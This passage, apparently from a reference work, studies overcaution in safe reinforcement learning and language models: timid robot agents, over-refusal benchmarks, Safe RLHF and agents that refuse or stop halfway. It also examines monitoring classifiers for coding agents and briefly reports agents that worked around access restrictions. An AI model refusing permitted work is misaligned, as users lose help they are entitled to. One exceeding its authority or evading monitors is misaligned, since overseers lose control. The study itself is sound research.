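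Bethell and colleagues report that the method cuts violations by about 40%, but this figure is for the first button task and compares the method with DDPG, which ignores safety. The method's cost there was 6.02, against 9.50 for DDPG. The conservative critic had a lower cost than either, at 5.57.

The researchers checked the flattening argument on the task with 20 hazards by comparing each critic's map with the true one. The mean squared error in the map's slopes was 0.10 for the new critic, 0.58 for the plain one and 1.95 for the conservative one. This supports their claim that the conservative critic gives the policy poor directions. It doesn't show that the critic's map is flat, because slopes that are too steep also produce a large error.

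The conservative critic was the most accurate at separating hazardous from safe areas, with an error of 0.04 against 0.08 for the new critic and 0.09 for the plain one. This also suggests that its cost estimates were not flat, since flat estimates would show no difference between areas. Bethell and colleagues attribute this accuracy to the critic raising the cost everywhere, but adding the same amount everywhere leaves the difference between two areas unchanged.

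### Two button-pressing tasks

The clearest differences appeared after training, when Bethell and colleagues ran each method ten times per task. All eight methods succeeded in every run of the two tasks where the car only had to drive to a goal. On the two button tasks, the car also had to avoid three wrong buttons, and some agents barely attempted the task. The table lists the easier button task first, and both had a cost budget of 5.

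| Method | Success rate | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID-Lagrangian | 0% / 0% | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0 / 0 |
| Plain critic | 50% / 0% | 2.63 / 0.11 | 0 / 0 |
| Conservative critic | 70% / 80% | 3.96 / 6.33 | 7.9 / 14.1 |
| Uncertainty-weighted critic | 100% / 100% | 6.41 / 8.51 | 15.9 / 13.6 |
| The same without refinement | 100% / 100% | 7.65 / 9.59 | 22.2 / 24.0 |
| CPO | 100% / 100% | 6.22 / 7.73 | 43.7 / 47.3 |

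The PID-Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty weight with a rule from control engineering that responds to the current excess cost, its running total and how fast it is changing. This method and the plain critic do best on cost in the table, but PID-Lagrangian has the worst success rate.

The agents that never pressed the button are timid, because the table shows that a permitted policy would earn more reward. On the harder task, a designer could let the uncertainty-weighted agent drive in a random 37% of episodes and keep the car parked in the rest. The average cost would be 0.37 × 13.6 ≈ 5, which meets the budget, and the average reward would be about 3.2. The PID-Lagrangian agent and the plain critic earned 0.07 and 0.11, so each has a gap of at least 3 from the best permitted policy.

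The same calculation weakens the case for the uncertainty-weighted critic. It achieved its perfect success rate with costs of 15.9 and 13.6, about three times the budget the designer had set. The result may show only that an agent succeeds more often when it can incur more cost.

The uncertainty-weighted agent may have stayed within the budget, because the reported costs may be on a different scale from the training costs. Bethell and colleagues give the cost of touching a hazard as 0.2, so averages over ten runs should be multiples of 0.02. But all 27 nonzero averages they report for the four driving tasks are multiples of 0.1, which is what whole-number costs would produce. If each contact counted as 1 in these runs and as 0.2 in training, the agent's costs of 15.9 and 13.6 correspond to 3.2 and 2.7 on the training scale, within the budget. The agent would then be a permitted policy, and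 on the harder task the two idle agents, which are timid on either scale, would each have a gap of more than 8.

Ten runs are also too few for fine comparisons. On the easier button task, the uncertainty-weighted critic's cost averaged 15.9 with a standard deviation of 28.4, and the conservative critic's averaged 7.9 with a standard deviation of 15.9, so the difference between the averages could easily be chance. In the simplest driving task, Bethell and colleagues report an average cost of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 2.1 for their method, and an average of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 6.0 for the conservative critic. Ten costs can have a standard deviation three times their average only if nine of them are zero. The difference between the methods therefore comes from two runs, one with a cost of 7 and the other with a cost of 20.

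The success rates are somewhat more reliable, though ten successes in ten runs are still compatible with a true rate as low as 74%. Across the two button tasks, the uncertainty-weighted critic succeeded in 20 runs out of 20 and the conservative critic in 15. Two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about one time in 20. But Bethell and colleagues do not say whether the ten runs came from one trained policy or several, and if they came from one, the figures may reflect a lucky or unlucky training run.

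Bethell and colleagues introduced refinement to prevent lasting over-conservatism, but on these tasks it added useful caution. It lowered both cost and reward, while success stayed at 100% with or without it.

Some of their conclusions do not match their figures. They write that the conservative critic lowers costs more aggressively than the plain one but loses reward through excessive conservatism. In the deployment runs, the conservative critic had lower costs than the plain one on three of the six tasks and higher costs on the other three. Those three included both button tasks, where it also earned more reward. They also credit their method with the highest reward and one of the lowest costs on the easier button task, but the version without refinement earned more reward, and four of the eight methods had lower costs than theirs.

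### A plain critic that gave up

On both button tasks, agents were more cautious with the plain critic than with the conservative critic, which is trained to overestimate danger. They succeeded in 5 of 20 runs with the plain critic and 15 of 20 with the conservative one. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would occur in fewer than 1 in 200 comparisons. Deliberate overestimation is therefore not the only cause of excessive caution, and it was not the main cause in this experiment.

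The agent with the plain critic learned the harder task and then stopped doing it. During training, it pressed the correct button many times before its total number of successes levelled off after about 1,000 episodes.

One possible cause is the penalty weight, λ. In Bethell and colleagues' training procedure, an episode with a cost of 30 raises λ by 25 times the step size, while an episode with no cost lowers it by only 5 times the step size. The agent therefore needs five cost-free episodes to undo one bad episode. A high λ can make parking the car the best policy, as in the five-cell corridor. The PID-Lagrangian agent, which also adjusts a penalty weight, never pressed the button in either task. RCPO, another method with an adjustable weight, succeeded in 0% of its runs on the easier task and 30% on the harder one.

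The conservative and uncertainty-weighted critics were also trained with an adjustable weight, so that cannot be the whole explanation. The hot stove effect may also matter, since an early overestimate of the danger of driving would keep the car parked.

The filter probably made the agent more cautious with all three critics. Bethell and colleagues set its threshold at 0.3, and two consecutive steps in a hazard exceed that, with an estimated cost of 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.39. The agent therefore looks for an alternative to any move that the critic predicts will lead straight to two steps of contact, even though the budget allows 25 steps of contact per episode.

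Bethell and colleagues compared the plain critic's estimates with the true costs only on the task with 20 hazards, where every agent reached the goal. They did not do this on the button tasks, so they could not tell whether the critic had exaggerated the danger there.

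## Over-refusal in language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also misjudge danger and refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines it, as several developers do, as declining to give a helpful response when a safe and plausible one exists. For example, a model over-refuses if it refuses to tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to look out for.

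Many of the harmless requests that models refuse contain an alarming word. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) collected others, such as the best way to gut a fish or how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft. When they asked where to buy a can of coke, the first version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, replied that it could not help anyone obtain illegal substances.

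### How a word comes to stand for danger

Developers usually teach refusal in two stages. They first train the model on example conversations that pair harmful requests with refusals. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same request, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the usual result as a binary decision, in which the model answers in full if the request looks safe and refuses otherwise.

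A safety-training set contains many more harmful requests than everyday use does. Suppose the word "kill" appears in 30% of the harmful requests in the set and 1% of the harmless ones, and half of the set is harmful. A model that goes by this word alone learns that a request containing it is harmful with probability

(0.5 × 0.30) ÷ (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.97

If only one real request in 1,000 is harmful, the correct figure is about 0.03. The fear model described earlier had the same fault, because it learned from equal numbers of dangerous and safe states.

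A model can do well in training without learning to take in the whole sentence, so it may refuse a harmless request because of a single word. Röttger and colleagues call this lexical overfitting and consider it the likely cause of the refusals they saw. They suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in harmful contexts in Llama 2's safety training data, but they could not check because Meta had not published the data.

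Some refusals do not fit this explanation. When Röttger and colleagues asked Llama 2 how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, its reply acknowledged the game but still declined to give such advice "whether in a video game or in real life". Of their 25 prompts with a safe context, such as a sport or a game, it fully refused 24 and partly refused the other. This looks more like too strict a rule than a misreading, and is equivalent to a danger threshold tighter than the designer needs.

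Telling a model that a request is authorised can also make it more likely to refuse. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports this for small models told that a request came with legal authority, and notes that a study of cybersecurity requests found the same for explicit authorisation. If refusals depended on the purpose of a request, a claim of authority would be unlikely to increase them unless such claims were often false. The result makes more sense if the legal language itself acts as a cue for refusal.

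Changing the training examples may weaken such cues. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) varies which parts of a refusal are used in safety training, and trains some models on the reasons for declining without the refusal statement. The changes barely affected scores on six tests of general ability. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model as it is. It identifies the words that trigger a refusal, then tells the model to ignore them, rephrases the request, or shifts the model's attention away from them. On four Llama models, these methods substantially increased the share of safe requests answered and kept the protection against harmful ones.

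### What the benchmarks count

XSTest has 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, 25 for each of ten types of resemblance, and 200 harmful questions for contrast. Most of the harmful questions differ from a harmless one by only a few words, such as asking about killing a person instead of a Python process. Röttger and colleagues read every answer and labelled it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. A reply that warned against killing time at an airport and then suggested ways to pass the time counted as a partial refusal.

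| Model | Harmless questions: full + partial refusal | Harmful questions: full + partial refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% + 21.6% | 99.5% + 0.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% + 15.6% | 97.5% + 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% + 0.8% | 23.5% + 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6% + 9.2% | 87.5% + 9% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% + 2% | 97.5% + 2% |

Without its original system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the conversation, Llama 2 fully refused 35 of the 250 harmless questions instead of 95. It still refused every harmful question at least in part, though four more of those refusals were only partial. On these questions, the original prompt therefore caused 60 needless full refusals and gave almost no extra protection. However, the harmful questions were blunt, and the prompt may have helped more against disguised ones.

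The measured rate of over-refusal depends on how refusals are counted. Human readers found that GPT-4 fully or partially refused 8.4% of harmless questions. A program that searched for stock phrases put the rate at 13.2%, partly because it counted sympathy for the owner of a dead hamster as a refusal.

Cui and colleagues built a much larger test, OR-Bench, with language models doing most of the work:

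1. A model with few safety restrictions wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy.
2. The same model rewrote each one into five requests that sounded dangerous but were meant to be harmless.
3. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten request was safe. If they objected, a model without safety moderation answered the request, and the voters judged the answer.

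OR-Bench contains 80,000 harmless prompts, including a hard set of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. It added 600 harmful prompts and tested 32 models. On the hard set, Llama 2 70B refused 96% of the prompts, Claude 3 Opus 91%, GPT-4o 6.7% and Llama 3.1 70B 3%. These figures are out of date, since all of these models are at least two years old.

Models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This would be expected if models differed mainly in the strictness of their threshold, since a stricter threshold raises both rates. For example, an early GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57% of the hard harmless prompts and a later version only 13%, but the later version also refused only 62% of the harmful ones. With a better estimate of danger, a model can refuse more harmful prompts without refusing more harmless ones. The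 GPT-4 models were much safer than the later GPT-3.5 Turbo and refused about as few harmless prompts.

Some refusals that the hard set counts as errors may have been correct, because some of its prompts may be harmful. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the rewritten prompts were harmful before the vote, about 1.8% would be afterwards. That would be 1,440 of the 80,000, more than the hard set contains. Selecting the prompts that models refuse raises the share that are harmful, because models refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a human-filtered version of the hard set with 962 prompts.

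These tests are now mostly too easy for recent models. Cui and colleagues already found that Llama 3 70B answered nearly all XSTest prompts properly. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test suites, describes the classic over-refusal suites as close to saturated. Newer tests therefore look for refusals in new settings. *Beyond Over-Refusal* adds multi-turn conversations, and *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* adds French and German.

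### A cost model and an adjustable weight

Safe RLHF is the closest technical link between refusal and the robots of the earlier sections. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, train a language model on the same constrained problem that a safe robot has to solve. Their annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. From the first set of judgements they train a reward model, and from the second a cost model, whose score is positive for a harmful answer and negative for a harmless one. The language model then learns to

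maximise average reward subject to average cost + *d* ≤ 0

where *d* is a margin that the designer chooses. As with the robots, an adjustable weight λ sets how heavily cost counts against reward.

Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, through three rounds of this training. According to their annotators, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model as more helpful, and the ratings imply that it would win about 89% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 5 or more favoured harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, weights of 0.5 or less did the reverse, and weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable weight. These results support the case against fixed penalties made at the start of this reference. They are weaker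 evidence about over-refusal, because the test prompts came mainly from safety categories and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

The method can even encourage over-refusal. Suppose a full answer to a harmless question has a reward of 3 and a cost of −1, and a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −6. Both responses count as harmless. After subtracting λ times the cost, the answer scores 3 + λ and the refusal scores 6λ, so the model refuses whenever λ exceeds 0.6. The same λ applies to every request, so harmful answers elsewhere in training can raise it above 0.6.

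The cost model's training makes such a gap in costs likely. Its labels record which of two answers is more harmful and whether each one is harmful at all. If both answers are harmless and both costs start at zero, the boundary between harmless and harmful, the ranking label pushes the less safe answer's cost up exactly as hard as the safety label pushes it down, so that cost stays at zero. Both labels push down the cost of the safer answer, which will often be a bare refusal.

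*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) replaces the cost with max(cost, 0), so that no answer gains by being more harmless than necessary. In the example both penalties become zero, and the model answers at any λ. The paper proposes this to fix the opposite problem, which it calls safety compensation, where very safe answers offset dangerous ones. Nine refusals with a cost of −6 each and one dangerous answer with a cost of 40 average −1.4, which meets the limit. The change can also make the model too cautious, because every answer must now have a cost of zero or less. If the cost model wrongly gives a harmless answer a cost of 0.5, λ can rise until the model refuses, however useful the answer would have been.

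Other methods change the constraint or when it applies. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) limits the whole distribution of costs, including the worst cases, relative to a reference model, and reports competitive helpfulness. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the trained model unchanged and weighs reward against cost during generation.

### A pessimistic limit on cost

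Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, bring deliberate overestimation into this setting. Their method, HC-RLHF, requires during training that

measured average cost + *K* × standard deviation of the costs ≤ limit

and then tests the finished model on prompts held back for the purpose. If the upper end of the confidence interval for the average cost exceeds the limit, the method returns no model at all, only the message "No Solution Found".

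The number *K* depends on how many answers the method measures at a time. With 90% confidence, batches of 64 answers and 4,000 answers in the final test, the formula from Chittepu and colleagues gives a *K* of about 0.69. If the costs have a standard deviation of 5, the average cost must be about 3.4 below the limit during training but only 0.1 below it in the final test. Most of the pessimism therefore comes from the small training batches. Chittepu and colleagues chose the amount of pessimism by experiment.

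Tests on small models of up to 3 billion parameters compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF. GPT-4 judged one pair of models on their answers to 100 prompts. It rated the HC-RLHF answer more helpful on 55 prompts and less helpful on 30, and more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29. If the two models were equally good, a helpfulness gap this large would occur about one time in 100, and a harmlessness gap this large about one time in 15. Where both answers were safe, the researchers' own reward model scored HC-RLHF's higher in 70% of cases for one model and 92% for another.

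So pessimism went with more helpfulness, which is surprising because a tighter limit can only remove permitted policies and cannot raise the highest reward available. If HC-RLHF earned more from the same reward model, the Safe RLHF run must have stopped well short of its best permitted policy. The comparison may therefore reflect how well training went more than the effect of the margin. Chittepu and colleagues also did not test for refusals of harmless requests in their main experiments, so a model could do well in them and still refuse the programmer's question.

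Their safety guarantee held in all 30 trials, but it covers only the learned cost model's average score. That score is hard to interpret because they dropped the labels for whether each answer is harmful and trained on rankings alone. A ranking determines only differences between costs. Adding 5 to every cost would leave the ranking unchanged but turn many "safe" answers into "unsafe" ones, so a limit of zero has no fixed meaning. Jang and colleagues criticized robot safety scores for the same reason, since those scores have no set relation to the probability of failure.

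### Judging the answer given

OpenAI's safe-completion training, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues developed for GPT-5, changes what the training rewards. One grader scores how well an answer complies with the safety policy, from 0 to 1, and another scores how helpful it is, also from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

An answer can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining the risk and offering a safe alternative. OpenAI's old policy on illicit behaviour depended on whether the user was asking for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new policy, an answer is unsafe if it would make harm materially easier to cause, so the model may describe common car-theft methods in general terms.

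When the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, a curt refusal gets almost no reward because it is barely helpful. Suppose a harmless answer has a helpfulness of 0.9 but the safety grader wrongly gives it 0.4. The answer's reward is 0.36, while a curt refusal with a helpfulness of 0.05 and a safety score of 1 gets only 0.05, so the model answers despite the error. A danger penalty with a large enough weight would have made it refuse. But a polite refusal with good alternatives might have a helpfulness of 0.5, which gives it a higher reward than the answer whenever the answer's safety score is below 0.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.56. An exaggerated estimate of danger can therefore still lead the model to replace a full answer with advice the user did not ask for.

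Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training, and also compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained on refusals. They collected four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. On a scale from 1 to 4, where a bare refusal scores 1, helpfulness rose by more than a point on malicious prompts and by a small but significant amount on harmless and dual-use ones. These averages include only the answers that the grader judged safe.

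People who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated answers to 2,000 further prompts about illicit behaviour:

| | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Same model, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

(The remaining comparisons of helpfulness were ties.)

These results are good evidence that the older training reduced helpfulness without improving safety, but weaker evidence about over-refusal. Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, where the model should not comply and the improvement is in how it declines. In the controlled comparison, helpfulness also rose by about half a point on 620 prompts related to biological weapons, but that average combines dangerous requests with harmless ones that resemble them.

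Judging the answer can also make a model more cautious. Yuan and colleagues describe a question about the equipment needed to ignite a firework material from a distance. o3 answered in full when the wording was neutral but refused when it sounded malicious, although both versions asked for the same information. GPT-5 withheld the figures even when the wording was neutral, and referred the user to the manufacturer's data and a licensed professional. GPT-5's behavior is more consistent but less helpful to a firework technician. Whether it counts as over-refusal depends on how much harm the figures could do.

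Later research has tried to improve refusals themselves. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity while it answers, so that it declines the same requests but adds explanations and constructive alternatives. This improves replies to harmful requests, but the benchmarks would still record a failure when the request is harmless, since Röttger and colleagues count a reply that offers only alternatives as a full refusal, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* counts indirect refusals along with direct ones.

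### How far the parallel with robots goes

In Safe RLHF, the cost model plays the same role as a robot's safety critic, but it is used only during training. The finished chatbot has no separate filter of this kind to block its answers, so a designer cannot make it less cautious by raising a threshold. The cost model's estimates are also harder to check against outcomes. An engineer can compare a robot's predictions with the number of falls, but nobody sees what most users do with an answer. Dai and colleagues relied on annotators, who agreed with one another on safety only 66.5% of the time.

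In both cases, one kind of error is worse than the other, since a dangerous answer can do far more harm than a needless refusal. Röttger and colleagues accept some over-refusal for this reason, and add that letting a model discuss violence freely in fiction would give users an easy way around its restrictions. Like Nesse's smoke detector argument, this supports refusing even when the estimated chance of harm is low, provided the estimate is accurate. It can justify refusing some borderline requests, but not refusing to explain how to kill a Python process, where the chance of harm is practically zero.

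A chatbot that refused everything would have a perfect record on harmful requests, much as a robot that stood still would avoid accidents. Developers therefore have to report refusal rates on both harmful and harmless requests, just as they have to report a robot's success rate alongside its accident count. In both cases, the best remedy is to provide a useful alternative to stopping or refusing. Thananjeyan and colleagues' robot arm did well partly because its recovery policy moved it somewhere useful instead of stopping it, and safe-completion training likewise gives the model a better option than refusing. Refusal can also cause harm. For example, a worried parent might ask the OR-Bench question about the physical effects of self-inflicted injuries.

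Chat refusals differ from the robot's excessive caution in how errors accumulate. A chat refusal is normally a single decision, and RLHF usually treats a whole answer as one step. The robot's estimated danger added up over roughly a hundred steps, so an average overestimate of 0.0003 per step used up a failure limit of 3%. For a single decision, the same error would use up only 0.03 percentage points of that limit. Accumulated penalties also made an agent quit a long corridor. This has no equivalent in a one-question chat, but it may have one when a model acts through tools over many steps.

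Labels are also much easier to get for language models than for robots. A robot has to go near the stairs to learn that its critic was wrong, so it can keep avoiding them indefinitely. A refused request stays on record, and a developer can have someone read it, or have another model answer it in private, without putting anyone at risk. Cui and colleagues did this for 80,000 prompts. Developers therefore don't need optimistic exploration, which can cause accidents, and errors caused by single words should be among the easiest to remove with more data. Models' nearly perfect scores on the older benchmarks fit that expectation, although developers may also have trained on similar prompts.

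Dual-use requests are harder to label because a firework technician and someone planning an attack may send the same text. Reading more requests would not show which of them had sent it. The developer still has to decide how much risk to accept, and users could not tell whether the developer had made a mistake in that decision or the model had misjudged the danger.

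## Tool-using language models that stop or decline

A language model becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, such as a command line or a browser, and lets it call them one after another until a task is done. Suppose a programmer asks one to delete the unused files in a project. An overcautious agent might decline because deleting sounds dangerous, or write instructions for the programmer instead of calling any tools. It might also ask permission before every command, or delete half the files and stop.

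A tool-using language model that declines a task is abandoning it, and stopping halfway is a kind of freezing. Stopping halfway can be worse than never starting. If the model stops while deleting files, for example, the programmer has to work out which ones are gone.

A model can also make few tool calls for reasons other than caution. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven small open models a tool that fetches web pages, along with harmful requests that each named a page to use. Mistral-7B called the tool for only 8% of the requests, but when it made no call, it gave a harmful answer from memory 64.5% of the time.

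An agent can also be right to ask a question. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told the company's coding agent, "cancel my job". The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although that job could have belonged to someone else.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a filter checks every step of a harmless task and wrongly blocks 1% of them, and a block ends the task. If the errors are independent, then

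chance of interruption = 1 − 0.99<sup>number of steps</sup>

If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of steps, and these errors are independent, it will interrupt 39% of 50-step tasks and 87% of 200-step tasks at least once. To interrupt only 5% of 200-step tasks, it could wrongly block no more than about one step in 3,900.

Independence means that an error on one step does not change the chance of an error on the next. Real errors probably cluster, because a filter that misclassifies one deletion is likely to misclassify the next. In the extreme case, the filter blocks every step of 1% of tasks and no steps of the others, so it interrupts 1% of tasks whatever their length. Clustering therefore reduces the number of interrupted tasks, but the same people get most of the interruptions. Someone whose work consists of deletions might find the agent useless while other users notice nothing wrong.

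The figures also change if the agent may try another way after a block:

| After a block | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The task ends | 39% | 87% |
| Another way works half the time | 22% | 63% |
| Another way works nine times in ten | 5% | 18% |

Mistaken blocks can cluster here too, since a filter that wrongly blocks one way of deleting a file may also block the others. An agent that looks for another way is still better off than the robot that froze when its filter blocked every move.

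### Developers' figures on wrongly blocked actions

Anthropic has published a false-alarm rate for auto mode, a setting in which a separate classifier approves or blocks the coding agent's actions in place of the user. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without approval. A fast first stage, instructed to err towards blocking, gives a yes or no on every other action, and a slower second stage re-examines the actions it flags.

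| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls by employees) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Actions beyond the user's authority let through (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |

If a block ended the task and errors were independent, the 0.4% error rate would end 18% of tasks with 50 checked actions and 55% of those with 200. Anthropic avoids this by telling the agent why an action was blocked and instructing it to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the agent stops and asks the user. If there is no user, the session ends.

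If errors were independent and occurred 0.4% of the time, three false alarms in a row would almost never happen, and 20 in total would take about 5,000 checked actions. But if the classifier wrongly blocked half of all attempts at some kind of action, it would block three attempts in a row one time in eight. These limits would therefore stop harmless tasks mainly where errors cluster.

The second stage reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous actions. If one action in 1,000 exceeds the user's authority, the second stage prevents about 81 false alarms per 1,000 actions and lets through 0.1 more dangerous actions. This tradeoff is worthwhile unless one such action does more harm than about 780 false alarms, each of which usually requires only one retry. Developers accept some false alarms partly because agents have exceeded their authority in the past. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended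 model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes agents that submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around access restrictions.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment where most actions need no approval. An automatic reviewer approves or rejects requests to act outside it. In a sample of its own work from March 2026, OpenAI found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of these requests and that 99.93% of all actions went ahead. If each rejection ended the task, a rejection rate of 0.07% would interrupt about 3% of 50-action tasks and 13% of 200-action tasks.

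OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation tells the agent to respond to a rejection by finding a materially safer path or asking the user. The website Claw Times reports, from OpenAI's account, that the reviewer rejected 7 of 720 actions in one internal sample. The agent found a safer path in four cases and stopped to ask in the other three. If manual approval had stopped all 720 actions, three stops would be consistent with OpenAI's statement that sessions stop for approval roughly 200 times less often than under manual approval. Seven rejections are too few to show how often a second attempt works.

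Both companies measured their own products on their own staff's work. Outside customers may use tools and services that the classifiers handle less well.

A developer can also make the model more or less willing to act. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but also refused malicious ones least often. Claude Sonnet 5 had moved the other way in June, when Anthropic reported that it refused malicious security requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also over-refused more. Both shifts look like changes in the threshold for refusing rather than better estimates of danger.

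Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for another model, Claude Fable 5.1, because the model had become more capable at cybersecurity. The company accepts that its classifiers will block some harmless uses while it works to reduce false alarms.

### Asking permission at every step

An agent that asks before each action may protect users less than it seems to, because they may not consider each request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they do seem to consider a question about the whole task.

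The high approval rate does not prove that the actions were harmless. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An agent that asks too often therefore makes its requests less effective as a safeguard. The testers knew that the code was not their own, so they may have been less careful than usual.

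OpenAI's reviewer rejected 0.9% of the requests that users had approved. Some of those rejections may have been correct, because users may have approved some dangerous requests, so the true false-alarm rate may be lower than 0.9%.

Anthropic's comparison with human testers measured only missed dangers. The company says it made its classifier stricter after an outside firm attacked it, which cut the miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%, but it does not say how many more harmless actions the stricter version blocks. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* gives a rough indication from one customer team, which found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, though that count includes justified blocks.

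### Training a model when to act and when to refuse

Auto mode and OpenAI's reviewer check the agent from outside. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (March 2026), Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues train the model to make the decision itself. At each step, the model writes a plan and may add an explicit safety check. It then calls a tool, gives its final answer or refuses. To refuse, it calls a tool that ends the task, and gives a reason in the call.

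The training works as follows:

1. The model attempts the same task four times.
2. A second model, GPT-4o, compares every pair of attempts and picks the safer and more appropriate one. A win counts 1 and a tie counts 0.5.
3. Each attempt's reward is its total from these comparisons, plus up to 2 points for correct formatting, minus a penalty for excessive length.
4. The training algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat the attempts that scored above the rest of the group.

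Agarwal and colleagues compare pairs because an agent that stops only after following a malicious instruction can get much the same individual score as one that refuses at once. They also tell the judge to mark down refusals of harmless tasks and to favour helping in borderline cases.

The judge did not always follow these instructions. In an example from the paper, a user asks for a summary of research on sound therapy. The best attempt found and read a research file, which earned it 2.5 points from the comparisons. Another attempt refused because it said the task needed professional expertise, and it earned 2 points. Two attempts that answered from general knowledge earned 1 and 0.5, so the training rewarded a needless refusal more than a mediocre answer.

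The method also compares rewards within each group of four attempts. If all four refuse a harmless task, each gets 1.5 points and the comparison provides no signal for changing the model's behavior. This would happen in about 3% of groups for a model that refuses 43% of harmless tasks, but in 66% of groups for one that refuses 90%. The method should therefore work better on a moderately cautious model than on one that refuses almost everything.

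Agarwal and colleagues tested the models on AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs each harmful task with a harmless one of similar difficulty. They trained three open models but gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 only the instructions and the refusal tool. The last column below is the score on attempted tasks times the share attempted, which assumes that a refused task scores zero.

| Model, before → after | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Score on harmless tasks attempted | Implied score on all harmless tasks |
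|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 0.77 → 0.75 | 0.44 → 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.44 → 0.52 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 0.66 → 0.70 | 0.57 → 0.54 |
| GPT-4o (no training) | 0% → 92% | 0% → 19% | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.80 → 0.61 |
| GPT-5 (no training) | 0% → 91% | 0% → 24% | 0.68 → 0.73 | 0.68 → 0.55 |

Phi-4 was the most cautious model before training, which more than halved its needless refusals. Its harm score on harmful tasks rose slightly, from 0.06 to 0.09. Qwen2.5-7B's harm score fell from 0.18 to 0.09, and it did more of the harmless work.

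On AgentHarm, GPT-4o and GPT-5 became much safer, but GPT-4o refused about a fifth of the harmless tasks and GPT-5 about a quarter. Agarwal and colleagues say that the safety gains do not reduce usefulness, and cite a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, on which both models completed slightly more harmless tasks than before. But the loss of usefulness on AgentHarm is large.

On the second benchmark, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's completion rate on harmless tasks rose from 44% to 85%. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gain to the model no longer getting stuck in endless reasoning loops. Reduced caution does not explain it, because the model wrote a safety check on only 0.1% of its turns in AgentHarm.

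To find out whether the explicit checks mattered, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with the plan and the refusal tool but without the separate check. This model refused fewer harmless tasks than the one trained with the check (7% versus 15%), but it scored lower on the harmless tasks it attempted (0.42 versus 0.61) and refused fewer harmful tasks (59% versus 87%).

The lower score without the checks cannot be fully explained by the model attempting harder tasks that the other version refused. Even if it had scored zero on all the extra tasks, its average would have dropped only to about 0.56. The model refused fewer tasks without the checks, but when refused tasks are counted as zero, it scored about 0.39 on all harmless tasks, against 0.52 with the checks.

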